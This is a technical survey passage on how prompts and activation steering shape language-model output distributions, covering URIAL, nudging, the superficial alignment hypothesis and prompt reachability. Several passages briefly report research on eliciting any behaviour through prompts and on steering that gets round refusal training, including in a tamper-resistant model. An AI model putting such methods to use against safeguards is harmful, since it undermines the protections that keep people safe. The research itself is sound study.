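Examples change p(c | x), the weight of each concept, but not p(y | c), the way the model writes given a concept. The persona questions show this difference. The matching answer was "Yes" for half of the questions and "No" for the other half, so a prompt that only made "Yes" more likely would not have increased matching answers on average. The examples instead raised the probability of whichever answer fitted the persona.

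This limits how close examples can bring a model to a particular target distribution. Consider again the model with four outputs, whose user wants only C or D. Suppose its original distribution mixes an ordinary concept, with a weight of 98%, and an unusual one, with a weight of 2%. Under the unusual concept, the model writes the four outputs in the proportions shown in the earlier table's prompted column. A long run of good examples can raise that concept's weight almost to 100%. The model then writes C or D 70% of the time, but in the wrong ratio. More examples of the same kind can't improve on this, because they only add weight to a concept that itself produces A or B 30% of the time. To get closer to the conditioned target, the user would need examples that pick out a narrower concept, and the model would need to have learned one.

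We can't tell from Bigelow and colleagues' data how large this error is in practice, because each of their questions has only one matching answer and so has no relative odds among wanted outputs to measure.

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) proved that when a model mixes distinguishable components in this way, every behaviour with a non-zero starting probability has a prompt that can bring it out. It also proved that the required prompt length grows only with the logarithm of the behaviour's rarity.

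### Prompting against steering

Anyone can type examples into a chatbot, but only someone who runs the model can steer its activations. The extra access would be worth having if steering controlled the output better than examples do.

The first large comparison, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), favoured prompts. It tested how well different methods could make instruction-tuned Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters work each of 500 concepts into answers to unrelated requests. For the prompting method, another language model wrote a prompt for each concept. A judge model then scored every answer from 0 to 2 on each of presence of the concept, relevance to the request, and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these three scores, which is low whenever any of them is low.

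Prompting averaged 0.894, and LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, averaged 0.615. The best steering method, ReFT-r1, which learns its vector through training, averaged 0.543. The difference between two averages, the kind of vector that Bigelow and colleagues used, scored only 0.239. Vectors from sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into many separate features, scored 0.165. Raising the steering strength made answers less relevant under every method. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, later brought sparse autoencoders close to the LoRA score by choosing and labelling the features more carefully, but LoRA had scored below prompting in all of the original settings.

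Steering is difficult partly because the right strength is hard to find. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million steered answers with three small tuned models. Depending on the model and method, 11% to 23% of these answers both showed the concept and answered the request coherently. These averages include many strengths that were clearly too low or too high, so a user who tuned the strength would do better. But the useful range of strengths varied widely between concepts, and some concepts went almost directly from no effect to incoherence. Surface features such as emojis were the hardest to produce, with success rates of 7% to 15%.

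Steering did better on summarization. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2026) compared the two methods on thirteen Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, using summaries of conversations, news and scientific papers. The smallest Llama's news summaries had an average sentiment of −0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1. A prompt asking for optimism raised this to 0.27, while steering raised it to 0.20 at a strength of 1 and to 0.79 at a strength of 2. On larger models the two methods were about equal.

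Steering had a drawback that prompting mostly avoided. At strengths above 2, the models began to invent facts that suited the intended sentiment, and at still higher strengths they kept repeating the same words. Combining a prompt with moderate steering gave the strongest control and the best balance between control and quality. This fits the additive formula, in which each method can supply part of the required log odds, so neither has to be extreme. However, Braun and colleagues didn't measure log odds, so their result doesn't test the formula.

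The comparison also depends on how precise the goal is. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compared prompting and steering on personality, sentiment and language features at three levels of detail. Prompting scored about the same at all three. Steering matched or beat it at the coarsest level but fell well behind at the two finer ones. Adding a few examples to the prompts improved their results further.

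### Steering that imitates a prompt

A fixed steering vector pushes every token in the same direction by the same amount. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, tested whether prompts do something similar. They ran the same answer through a model twice, with and without an instruction in the prompt, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others.

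They then trained a form of steering to reproduce this pattern. It uses the current activation to set the steering strength at each token, and the best version does this at every layer. The training used only answers in which the prompt had succeeded, so the method in effect imitates prompting with the failures filtered out. The table shows scores on the part of AxBench with concepts taken from sparse autoencoder features at layer 20 of the two Gemma models.

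| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference between averages | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Prompt-imitating steering, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |

The gain over prompting came from expressing the concept more strongly, and on the smaller model the answers became noticeably less relevant. The training answers for this benchmark also came from a frontier model rather than Gemma itself, an advantage the plain prompt didn't have.

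On three tuned models that had to adopt a personality trait, the new method slightly outperformed prompting on the two Llamas and did much better on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by 83.9 to 71.6, at equal coherence. The tuned Gemma-2-9B followed 71.9% of formatting instructions with the best imitation of prompting and 85.7% with the prompt itself. Some of these instructions contain a detail, such as the number of sections to write, that a single vector for "sections" can't carry. Combining the prompt with steering raised the figure to 93.1%, again with a variant that Heyman and Vandeputte had trained on successful answers. *Steer Like the LLM* (ICML 2026) deals with single instructions and doesn't offer a replacement for a full system prompt.

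Attention heads help explain why changing the activations can stand in for a prompt. An attention head is the part of a layer that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each token, it takes a weighted average of vectors, called values, from the tokens before it. A prompt token adds one more value with its own weight. Suppose an existing token has weight 3 and value 0, and the prompt token has weight 1 and value 8. Together they contribute 3·0 + 1·8 = 8 to the weighted sum, with a total weight of 4. Without the prompt token, steering can produce the same contribution by giving the existing token a weight of 4 and a value of 2.

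*One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) proves that a suitable vector exists under certain conditions on the head, if everything else stays fixed. The match is exact for one state of the token reading the context. For other states, the error can grow in proportion to their distance from a set of states where the match still holds. Longer prompts tend to shrink that set. The theorem doesn't establish that steering and prompting are equivalent when a whole model generates text freely.

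Steering can also be applied more like a prompt, only at the start. In tests on four Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models, steering only the last token of the prompt, or that token and the next four, often kept most of the effect of steering throughout and did less damage to general ability. Whether steering or prompting worked better depended on the task. Prompts did well at sentiment, politeness and putting the final answer to a mathematics problem in a box, but steering was better at getting the answer in plain text. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models tend to box such answers, and that a prompt is less effective when it asks for something a model doesn't tend to do. If so, steering may be most useful for outputs that a model rarely produces, though one formatting task is weak evidence for this.

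### Why no prompt reproduces a steered state

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that, almost surely, no prompt puts a model into exactly the internal state that steering produces, however well the prompt imitates steering. "Almost surely" means with probability one over the random weights from which training starts.

The proof relies on there being only countably many prompts but uncountably many possible activations. A model with a fixed vocabulary and a limited context can receive only finitely many prompts. Each one produces a single activation at a given layer and position, so the activations that prompts can produce are isolated points in a high-dimensional space. Steering moves the activation away from one of these points, and it would land exactly on another only by coincidence.

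Mishra and colleagues prove that the coincidence has probability zero by treating the squared distance between the steered activation for one prompt and the ordinary activation for another as a function of the model's weights. If the network uses smooth components of a standard kind, this function is real-analytic, which means that it equals its own Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, so they only need to find one setting of the weights for which the distance isn't zero, and they construct one. An earlier theorem about ordinary prompts extends the result from random starting weights to trained ones, because a finite number of training steps preserves the property.

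Steering vectors usually come from the model's own activations, so they aren't independent of its weights. A separate theorem covers vectors made from the difference between two averages. Someone could choose a vector so that the steered state matches another prompt's state at one token, but the two states almost surely differ at the next token.

The researchers looked for prompts that would produce the same activations as steering in three tuned models with about a billion parameters or fewer. An algorithm that tries every token in the vocabulary recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token. The closest tokens usually spelled out the original prompt, which gave the unsteered answer. When the prompt included 32 or 64 examples, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct stopped refusing certain requests, as it did under steering, but its activations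 were farther from the steered ones than they had been with no examples.

Mishra and colleagues present this as a reply to Bigelow and colleagues, and it does show that examples and steering work through different internal states. But the additive formula predicts the probabilities of answers, and two different states can give an answer nearly the same probability. The Llama experiment found similar behaviour from dissimilar states. Mishra and colleagues also write in a caption that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt". This goes further than their theorem, because the proof concerns exact equality of activations and sets no minimum distance between the output distributions.

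Exact equality is a strict standard. By the earlier theorem, two different prompts almost surely never share an internal state either, so "Answer in French" and "Please answer in French" put a model into different states, though a reader might never notice a difference in the answers. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Heyman and Vandeputte found that from the tenth layer on, their imitation of a prompt came closer to that prompt's activations than a second prompt with an equivalent instruction did. A finite set can also come very close to a point it doesn't contain. No fraction with a denominator below 1,000 equals π, but 355/113 differs from it by less than one part in ten million. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work.

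The theorem matters more for safety testing, because a researcher who makes a model misbehave by steering hasn't shown that a user could do the same with a prompt. In one of Mishra and colleagues' tests, a simple prompt attack never worked on a Llama 3 model trained to resist tampering, but steering worked in 91% of cases.

Steering doesn't generally reach an exact target distribution either. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, consider vectors added just before the output layer, with a separate vector for each position in the text. They point out that these vectors usually can't produce the exponential tilt exactly, because the vector at each position is the same for every text the model might have written up to that point, whereas the tilt may require a different change after each text. One can still use a steered model as a proposal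 distribution and then correct its samples (see "Sampling with explicit weights").

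## Prompting a base model to answer like a tuned assistant

Most prompts have no explicit target distribution to check the result against. A prompt meant to make a base model answer like an assistant can have one, because developers often release a base model together with its instruction-tuned version. Researchers can use the tuned model's output distribution as the target and compare samples from the two models.

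A prompt can make a base model match a tuned model's most likely answer without matching its whole distribution. Suppose all answers are single words, and the tuned model gives A with probability 0.9 and B with 0.1. The prompted base model gives A with probability 0.4, and B and five other words with 0.1 each. Both models write A at temperature zero, so comparing those answers shows no difference, but the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.5.

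### The URIAL prompt

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2024), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, introduced a fixed prompt called URIAL, short for "Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context ALignment". It opens with general instructions that describe a list of conversations between a human and a helpful, honest assistant. Three questions with answers follow: how to torture a friend who stole money, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and what the common types of renewable energy are. The answers imitate a chatbot's style, with a friendly opening, often a numbered list, and a polite close. The answer about torture is a refusal that suggests talking to someone or going to the authorities. The user's own question comes last, under the same heading as the others. The whole prompt takes 1,011 tokens. As described in the previous section, the examples serve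 as evidence that the text is an assistant's transcript.

The design came from a comparison of Llama-2-7B with its tuned version. Lin and colleagues had the tuned model answer 1,000 questions at temperature zero. For each token in these answers, they gave the base model the answer up to that point and checked how highly it ranked that token. The base model ranked the tuned model's token first in 77.7% of positions and among its top three in 92.2%. The remaining tokens mostly expressed style or caution, such as "Hello", "However" and "Remember". Tokens that carried facts, such as "Chihuahua" in an answer about the smallest breed of dog, usually ranked first in both models.

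These figures describe ranks, and the base model was always given the tuned model's preceding tokens as context. A token outside the base model's top three has a probability of at most one quarter. A 200-token answer would contain about 16 such tokens, and the base model would give them a combined probability of at most one in four billion. If the tuned model gave each of them a probability of 0.8, their combined probability would be about 3%. Two models can therefore agree at most positions and still differ enormously in how likely they are to write the whole answer.

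To test the prompt, Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 score the helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement of answers to 800 ordinary requests, and had ChatGPT score the safety of answers to 200 harmful ones. The table gives the average of the six scores, each out of 5.

| Model | Base, question only | Base with URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
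| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The prompt did better than tuning on the two stronger base models. In one example, the tuned Mistral wrongly answered that Facebook had not changed its name, while the prompted base model gave the new name. But the models generated every answer at temperature zero, so the test covers only the typical answer. It also measures quality rather than resemblance to the tuned model, and a prompted model that outscores the tuned one hasn't reproduced its distribution.

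### Follow-up questions and stronger models

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with more models, including base GPT-4. It used MT-Bench, a benchmark in which each question has a follow-up and GPT-4 scores the answers out of 10.

| Model | First answer: URIAL | First answer: tuned | Second answer: URIAL | Second answer: tuned |
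|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The prompt beat tuning only on first answers, and only for two models that Lin and colleagues had already tested. It did much worse on follow-ups, probably because its examples contain none. Adding a follow-up to each example raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on follow-ups to 6.44. Keeping the original prompt and adding three new examples with follow-ups under a separate heading instead raised the score to 6.71, about a point below the tuned model.

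Some of URIAL's success came from the sampling settings. Lin and colleagues had used temperature zero and a penalty on repeated tokens. With those settings and no examples, the base Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers, against 7.00 with URIAL. Sampling at temperature 1 with no truncation draws from the model's actual distribution, apart from the effect of the repetition penalty. In that setting, the prompted model's answers got clearly worse, while the tuned model's score hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the setting lets in unlikely tokens that lower quality. If so, the prompt had improved the base model's most likely answers but left too much probability on poor ones. This is the study's only evidence about the wider distribution, since its other scores measure single answers.

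The content of the examples also mattered. When the researchers paired each of the three answers with the wrong question, Mistral's first score fell from 6.99 to 5.04, below the 6.52 it got with no examples in that experiment. Answers taken from unrelated kinds of task lowered it to 4.13. But with the three correct answers and no questions, Mistral scored 6.94, nearly as much as with the full prompt.

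Adding examples raised the first score until there were 10 to 30, and then it levelled off. Zhao and colleagues conjecture that the model infers a style from the examples, but that the signal is too weak for a large number of them to help. The plateau also fits the Bayesian account in the previous section, in which examples add weight to a concept without changing how the model writes under it. Choosing the examples by search worked better than adding random ones and raised Llama-3.1-8B to 7.81, still below the tuned model's 8.27.

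The researchers also fine-tuned base models on the same examples. On first answers, prompting and fine-tuning did equally well for Mistral with up to 50 examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 examples to match the best prompt. Fine-tuning was clearly better on follow-up questions, even though its training data contained only single questions. A short prompt is therefore a reasonable substitute for a small amount of tuning, but the official tuned models have had far more tuning than that.

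### How tuning changes the spread of answers

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, sampled five answers per question instead of one, at temperature 0.5. They used 434 questions on disputed topics and 50 open-ended requests for information or advice. They measured the similarity of two answers by dividing the number of distinct word stems found in both by the number found in at least one.

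For the base Llama 2 7B, the average similarity between answers to the same question was 0.17 on the disputed topics and 0.11 on the open-ended requests. For the tuned version, it was 0.36 and 0.34. With the URIAL prompt, the base model reached 0.23 and 0.24, which closed about a third of the gap on the disputed topics and a little over half on the open-ended requests.

Lake and colleagues attribute most of the lost diversity to two changes. The first is quality control, which removes useless answers such as the block of data listing medicines and doses that the base model once produced when asked what to take for a cold. The second is that tuned answers are longer and combine information that the base model spreads over several samples. On the disputed topics, average length rose from 37 words to 412. GPT-4 judged how much of each base answer the tuned answer covered and how helpful the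 base answer was. Base answers with a lot of information missing from the tuned answer tended to be unhelpful. Lake and colleagues give no percentage for either change, so "largely explained" is a judgement from these patterns.

Tuning also changed the stance of the answers. The base model mostly answered yes or no to a disputed question, while the tuned model usually presented both sides and did so more consistently. Lake and colleagues describe this as a move from distributional pluralism, in which different samples express different views, to Overton pluralism, in which one answer covers several views. A reader who wants one balanced answer loses little, but someone who draws many samples can no longer use them to see how often each view comes up (see "Asking a model for a random draw").

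The same study then tried to make base models imitate particular tuned ones. The table shows how closely base Llama 2's answers to the open-ended requests resembled an answer from the tuned version.

| Prompt given to the base model | Best of five samples | Average of five samples |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| URIAL | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| URIAL's questions, answered by the tuned model | 0.28 | 0.24 |
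| The same, with summaries of the answers | 0.33 | 0.28 |

In the last row, the prompt also contains a summary of the answer that the base model is supposed to match. Lake and colleagues compare the 0.33 in that row with the tuned model's average similarity to itself, 0.34, and conclude that prompting can recover tuned behaviour. But the 0.33 is a best-of-five score. The base model's average, which is the fair comparison, is 0.28 with the summary and 0.24 without it.

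Mistral came closer. With summaries, the base model's average similarity to the tuned model's answer was 0.31, higher than the tuned model's 0.29 with itself. But the base model's samples were also more similar to each other, at 0.38, than the tuned model's were, presumably because they all followed the same summary. The experiment shows that a base model can write something close to a given tuned answer when told roughly what it contains, but not that it would produce the tuned model's various answers in the right proportions.

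### Replacing the least certain tokens

If tuning mostly changes a small number of stylistic tokens, one could let the base model write nearly everything and replace only those tokens. Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *Nudging*, do this with a small tuned model. The large base model writes until the probability of its most likely next token falls below a threshold, typically 0.3 or 0.4. The small model then supplies one word, and the base model continues. The base model's uncertainty is a good sign of where it differs from a tuned model. When the tuned Llama-2-70B solved maths problems, the base version's top probability was below 0.5 at only 11% of positions, but these included over 80% of the positions where the tuned model's choice was outside the base model's three most likely tokens.

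In the paper's main example, 39 girls and 4 boys try out for a basketball team and 26 are called back. Asked how many didn't make it, the base Llama-2-70B answers 21. When the small model inserts "Sure, I'd" at the start and "So, let's" later, the base model works through the problem and correctly answers 17. In another example, about the cost of a trip, the inserted words are mostly connecting phrases such as "Here are", "Let's" and "So". After the base model works out the total, the small model writes the closing statement.

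The method raised the base Llama-2-70B's average score over eleven benchmarks from 33.8% to 57.9%, slightly above the 56.7% of its tuned version. The small tuned model alone scored 42.5%. The base Gemma-2-27B rose from 12.4% to 70.3%, compared with 74.4% for its tuned version. On most benchmarks, about 10% of the tokens came from the small model. On open-ended requests, the share was 5.5% for Gemma, 15.7% for Llama and 17.9% for OLMo, another family of open models.

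In nudging, the tuned model keeps responding to what the base model has just written, so nudging isn't a prompt. On the same benchmarks, URIAL scored about ten points lower than nudging for Llama and Gemma and almost 25 points lower for OLMo, where the prompt caused the base model to refuse harmless questions. On open-ended requests the two methods scored similarly, with URIAL slightly ahead for Llama and Gemma. Fei and colleagues always took the most likely token, so these results again concern the typical answer.

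Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, used a similar method to study the distribution itself. They measured the branching factor, the effective number of choices a model has at each token. It is the exponential of the average entropy per token, so a model that always chooses evenly between two tokens has a branching factor of 2. Tuning typically reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five, and at the start of an answer sometimes from about 12 to 1.2. Over 100 tokens, even a twofold reduction divides the effective number of answers by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

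When Yang and colleagues inserted single words from a tuned Llama-3-8B into the output of the base Llama-3-70B, the base model's branching factor fell to the low level typical of tuned models. They infer that tuning steers a model towards stylistic openings such as "Sure", which already lead to a narrow range of continuations in the base model. Branching factor describes the whole distribution, but only how concentrated it is. A model that chooses evenly between A and B has the same branching factor as one that chooses evenly between C and D. On science and maths questions at temperature 0.6, the base Llama-3-70B had a branching factor of 1.31 and the tuned version 1.28, yet the base model's accuracy varied much more from sample to sample.

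### Whether tuning only selects existing behaviour

These experiments bear on the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. According to this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities before tuning, and tuning teaches it which style or format to use with users. Critics have replied that performance on many tasks keeps improving with a great deal of further training.

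The dispute depends partly on what counts as superficial. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) define a task's difficulty as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score using the model's weights. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, so all three can be compared by size. For the base versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo3, programs of about 151 kilobytes were enough for strong results on some tasks, but the best results could take megabytes or gigabytes. After tuning, far shorter programs reached the same scores. A 1,000-token prompt with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can carry only about two kilobytes, so a prompt like URIAL can be too short to draw out an ability that the base model already has.

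Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, found that how closely a prompted base model matches a tuned one depends on the task. Prompting with URIAL cut the base Llama-2-7B's rate of harmful answers from 66% to 7%, close to the tuned model's zero. But it raised accuracy on school maths problems only from 3.7% to 4.9%, while the tuned model scored 23.0%. On a test of truthfulness, the prompted model scored 41% and the tuned model 68%.

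Chen and colleagues also retrained only the base model's output layer to copy the tuned model's next-token probabilities. This raised the maths score to 14.0% and truthfulness to 66%. The KL divergence between the retrained and tuned models' next-token distributions fell almost to zero for about the first ten tokens, but a gap remained later in the answers. This compares probabilities directly, but for a retrained model rather than a prompted one. It suggests that the opening style is easy to copy and the later reasoning is harder.

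The older results may not carry over to current models, because tuning is now more extensive. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) contrasts the small, curated datasets of early tuning with today's much larger training pipelines. Fei and colleagues saw a sign of this with Llama 3, where the tuned model contributed more than style. Its tuning included extra work on maths, coding and reasoning. When the small tuned model nudged the large base model, the pair solved 68.5% of the school maths problems, fewer than the 73.3% the small model solved alone.

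Base models have changed too. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) reports that base Qwen3 models already write organised, numbered answers, while base Llama-3 models often repeat themselves or echo the prompt. A prompt therefore has less to correct in Qwen3's output. But *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), which compares models with human behaviour in experiments, found that the gap between base and tuned models has widened in newer generations.

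It can be hard to tell from samples whether tuning amplifies a behaviour or creates it. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compared the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B on introspective questions. The word "experience" appeared in 15% of the base model's answers and 35% of the tuned model's, which multiplies the odds by about three and is consistent with amplification. "Philosophy" rose to 34% from below 9%, where the study can't distinguish a real rate from noise, so the word may have been rare or almost absent in the base model. The two models also received differently formatted prompts. The study proposes giving the base model a few examples in a matching format as a cleaner comparison, but didn't run it.

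## Searching for a prompt that produces a chosen distribution

People wrote most of the prompts described so far, guided by what seemed likely to help. Another approach is to choose the target distribution first and have a computer search for a prompt that produces it. A hand-written prompt may fail only because its writer didn't think of better words, so a search is a fairer test of what prompts can do.

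### Fitting a single next-token distribution

Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025), in *Distribution Prompting*, ran this search for a single next token. They picked a target distribution p over the whole vocabulary, kept the model's weights fixed, and looked for the prompt whose next-token distribution q minimizes the KL divergence KL(p‖q). This divergence is large when q gives very little probability to a token that p favours.

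The prompts were five positions long. For a hard prompt, which is made of real tokens, the algorithm works from left to right. At each position, it uses the gradient to estimate which vocabulary token would reduce the divergence most and inserts that token. It repeats this process until the divergence settles. For a soft prompt, gradient descent adjusts five free vectors directly. Different starting points gave noticeably different results, so the researchers typically ran five searches per target and kept the best. They tested the base models GPT-2, Llama3.2-1B, Falcon-7B and Llama3-8B.

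Most of the targets were random sets of logits, adjusted to give a distribution with a chosen entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, from zero when one token has all the probability to log V when all V tokens are equally likely.

With soft prompts, the divergence in all four models was smallest for targets of very low entropy, peaked at moderate entropy, and fell again as entropy approached its maximum. Hard prompts generally did worse than soft ones, and prompts that mixed the two improved as the number of soft positions grew. Prompt length had little effect on how the divergence varied with entropy.

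The fall at the high end is partly arithmetic. A flat distribution over V tokens has a divergence of log V − H from any target with entropy H, whichever tokens the target favours. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, log V is 17 bits, so a flat distribution is one bit away from every target with 16 bits of entropy. A prompt can do well there without matching any detail of the target. At moderate entropy it has to raise the probability of the right tokens, and on Llama3.2-1B the best soft prompts produced distributions more spread out than the targets.

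How closely a prompt can match a target distribution depends on the target's shape as well as its entropy. After "I love", Llama3.2-1B gives a few tokens far more probability than the rest, whereas a random target with the same entropy has no such peaks. Wang and colleagues built targets with a few dominant tokens and found that prompts matched these better than they matched random targets of equal entropy. The improvement was largest with a single dominant token.

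Distributions produced by language models were also easier to match. The researchers fed Llama3.2-1B random strings of tokens, took its next-token distributions as targets, and searched for hard prompts that would reproduce them. The search came closer to these 100 targets than to random ones with the same entropies. This is unsurprising, because at least one prompt produces each of these targets exactly. But for soft prompts, the targets were still easier to match than random ones after the researchers shuffled which token received which probability, and targets taken from other language models were easier too. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from the typical shape of these distributions, which have a few likely tokens and a long tail.

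These results are encouraging for someone who wants one rare token to dominate, since that target has low entropy. Giving a hundred chosen words equal chances is harder. A small test tried such targets, using random sets of nouns, verbs, adjectives or proper nouns. For each of the three models compared, Llama3.2-1B and two small Qwen2.5 models, the instruction-tuned version came less close to the target than the base version.

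### The softmax bottleneck

Wang and colleagues found that untrained networks with random weights produced the same curve. They therefore rejected the explanation that the difficulty at moderate entropy comes from training, which rewards a model for concentrating its probability on the one token that came next. They suspect either the transformer, the standard architecture of language models, or the softmax, the step that turns logits into probabilities, but they did not identify the cause.

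A known limit on the softmax step, called the softmax bottleneck, would explain much of the difficulty of finding a prompt that produces a chosen distribution. Before choosing the next token, the model reduces the whole prompt to one vector h of d numbers. Each token v in the vocabulary has a fixed vector w_v of the same length, and its logit is the dot product w_v · h. In the smallest GPT-2, d is 768 and the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so 768 numbers determine about 50,000 logits. A prompt, hard or soft, can change only h, so most combinations of logits cannot be produced by any prompt.

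Word analogies give a simple example. Suppose the vector for "queen" equals the vector for "king" minus that for "man" plus that for "woman". The logits then obey the same equation, and after exponentiation every prompt must satisfy

P(queen) · P(man) = P(king) · P(woman)

If the target gives "queen" and "man" a probability of one half each, the product of their probabilities is 0.25. The equation requires the product for "king" and "woman" to be 0.25 too, but no probability is left for those words. The closest a prompt can come, measured by KL divergence, is to give each of the four words a probability of 0.25, which leaves a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats. Real word vectors follow such analogies only roughly, so the limit is less strict in a real model. Still, Chang and McCallum reported in 2022 that GPT-2 often can't rank two words with different meanings above all others after an ambiguous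 text, and they traced the problem to relations of this kind.

The bottleneck fits the pattern of the search results. One token usually dominates if h points towards that token's vector, and a flat distribution only requires the logits to be nearly equal. A random target between these extremes requires tens of thousands of unrelated logits. The limit comes from the sizes of h and the vocabulary, so untrained networks have it too. But Wang and colleagues didn't isolate its effect, for instance by varying only d, so we don't know how much of the curve it explains.

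Hard prompts are further limited by their number. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ five-token prompts, which can produce at most 10²⁵ distributions. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) applies a similar argument to tasks. If a prompt carries B bits of information about which of K equally likely tasks the user has in mind, any system that must identify the task from the prompt will be wrong with probability at least 1 − (B + 1)/log₂ K. With 1,024 tasks and a prompt that carries five bits, the probability of error is at least 40%.

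### Which outputs a prompt can force

The lowest-entropy target is a single chosen output. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, studied such targets with ideas from control theory, the engineering of steering a system towards a desired state. They called an output reachable from a given text if putting some prompt before the text makes the model write that output immediately after the text. They assumed temperature zero, so the model always writes its most likely token.

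In one study, researchers took short passages from Wikipedia and searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that would force a chosen next token. They tested the base versions of Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B and Llama-7B.

| Token to be forced | Models | Share of tokens reached |
|---|---|---|
| The one that came next in the article | All three | At least 97% |
| One of the model's 75 most likely | All three | At least 85% |
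| Drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary, from most to least likely | Falcon-7B | 46% |

Among the tokens the search reached, prompt length hardly depended on how unlikely the token had been without a prompt. A prompt of four tokens or fewer could make some of the least likely tokens the most likely. An output's low probability without a prompt is therefore weak evidence that no prompt can make it likely.

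However, reachability doesn't measure most of the distribution. A token can be the most likely with a probability of only 2% if the other 98% is spread thinly enough. Bhargava and colleagues listed as an open problem "distributional control", which means using a prompt to make the whole output distribution match a chosen one.

The percentages are also lower bounds, because a better search might have succeeded where theirs failed. They did prove that some outputs are unreachable for a single attention layer. If the passage itself shifts the layer's output too far from the desired one, no prompt of k tokens can offset the shift, and the largest shift a prompt can offset grows at most in proportion to k.

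For a whole transformer, there is probably no efficient way to test whether a suitable prompt exists. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether any hard prompt of reasonable length makes a given answer probable enough, even for one question with one answer. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The proof uses transformers constructed to encode logic puzzles, so it concerns the worst case, and the high success rates in the table suggest that many ordinary cases are easier. The paper also proves that when a prompt is much longer than the task, a transformer will, with high probability, give the same answer to all queries with the same length and last token.

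Longer outputs are harder to force. At temperature zero, each prompt leads to one output, so prompts of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can force at most 10⁵⁰ different outputs, while there are 10¹⁰⁰ texts of twenty tokens. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) extends this argument to soft prompts, which are freely chosen vectors. Because a computer stores numbers with limited precision, a model can distinguish only finitely many of these vectors. The length of text that prompts can force grows in proportion to the length of the prompt, and beyond a threshold length, the share of texts that can be forced falls exponentially.

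This result also applies to sampling. If a text has a probability above one half, each of its tokens must be the most likely one at that step, so the model would also write it at temperature zero. Therefore, for most long texts, which no prompt can force at temperature zero, no prompt can raise the probability above one half either. But most long texts are random strings of tokens, which few users would want.

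### Control over a property of the answer

Users more often want an answer with some property than an exact string. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) defines a value of a property as reachable from a given opening of a conversation if some request produces it, and as controllable if it is reachable from nearly all openings.

Their method treats the model as a sealed box. It divides the possible values of the property into N bins, sends the model m requests drawn at random from a chosen set, and records which bins the answers fall into. If

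m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N)/log(1 − p))

then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the answers will include every bin that has a probability of p or more. For ten bins, with p and δ both at 5%, 104 requests are enough. If a bin is still empty after that, one can be 95% confident that such requests produce it less than 5% of the time.

Extending the guarantee to bins with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 5,300 requests. This number grows roughly as 1/p, where p is the bin's probability, as it does in rejection sampling, so the guarantee is weakest for rare outputs. The guarantee also applies only to the set of requests the tester chose, and a better-designed prompt might fill a bin that those requests left empty.

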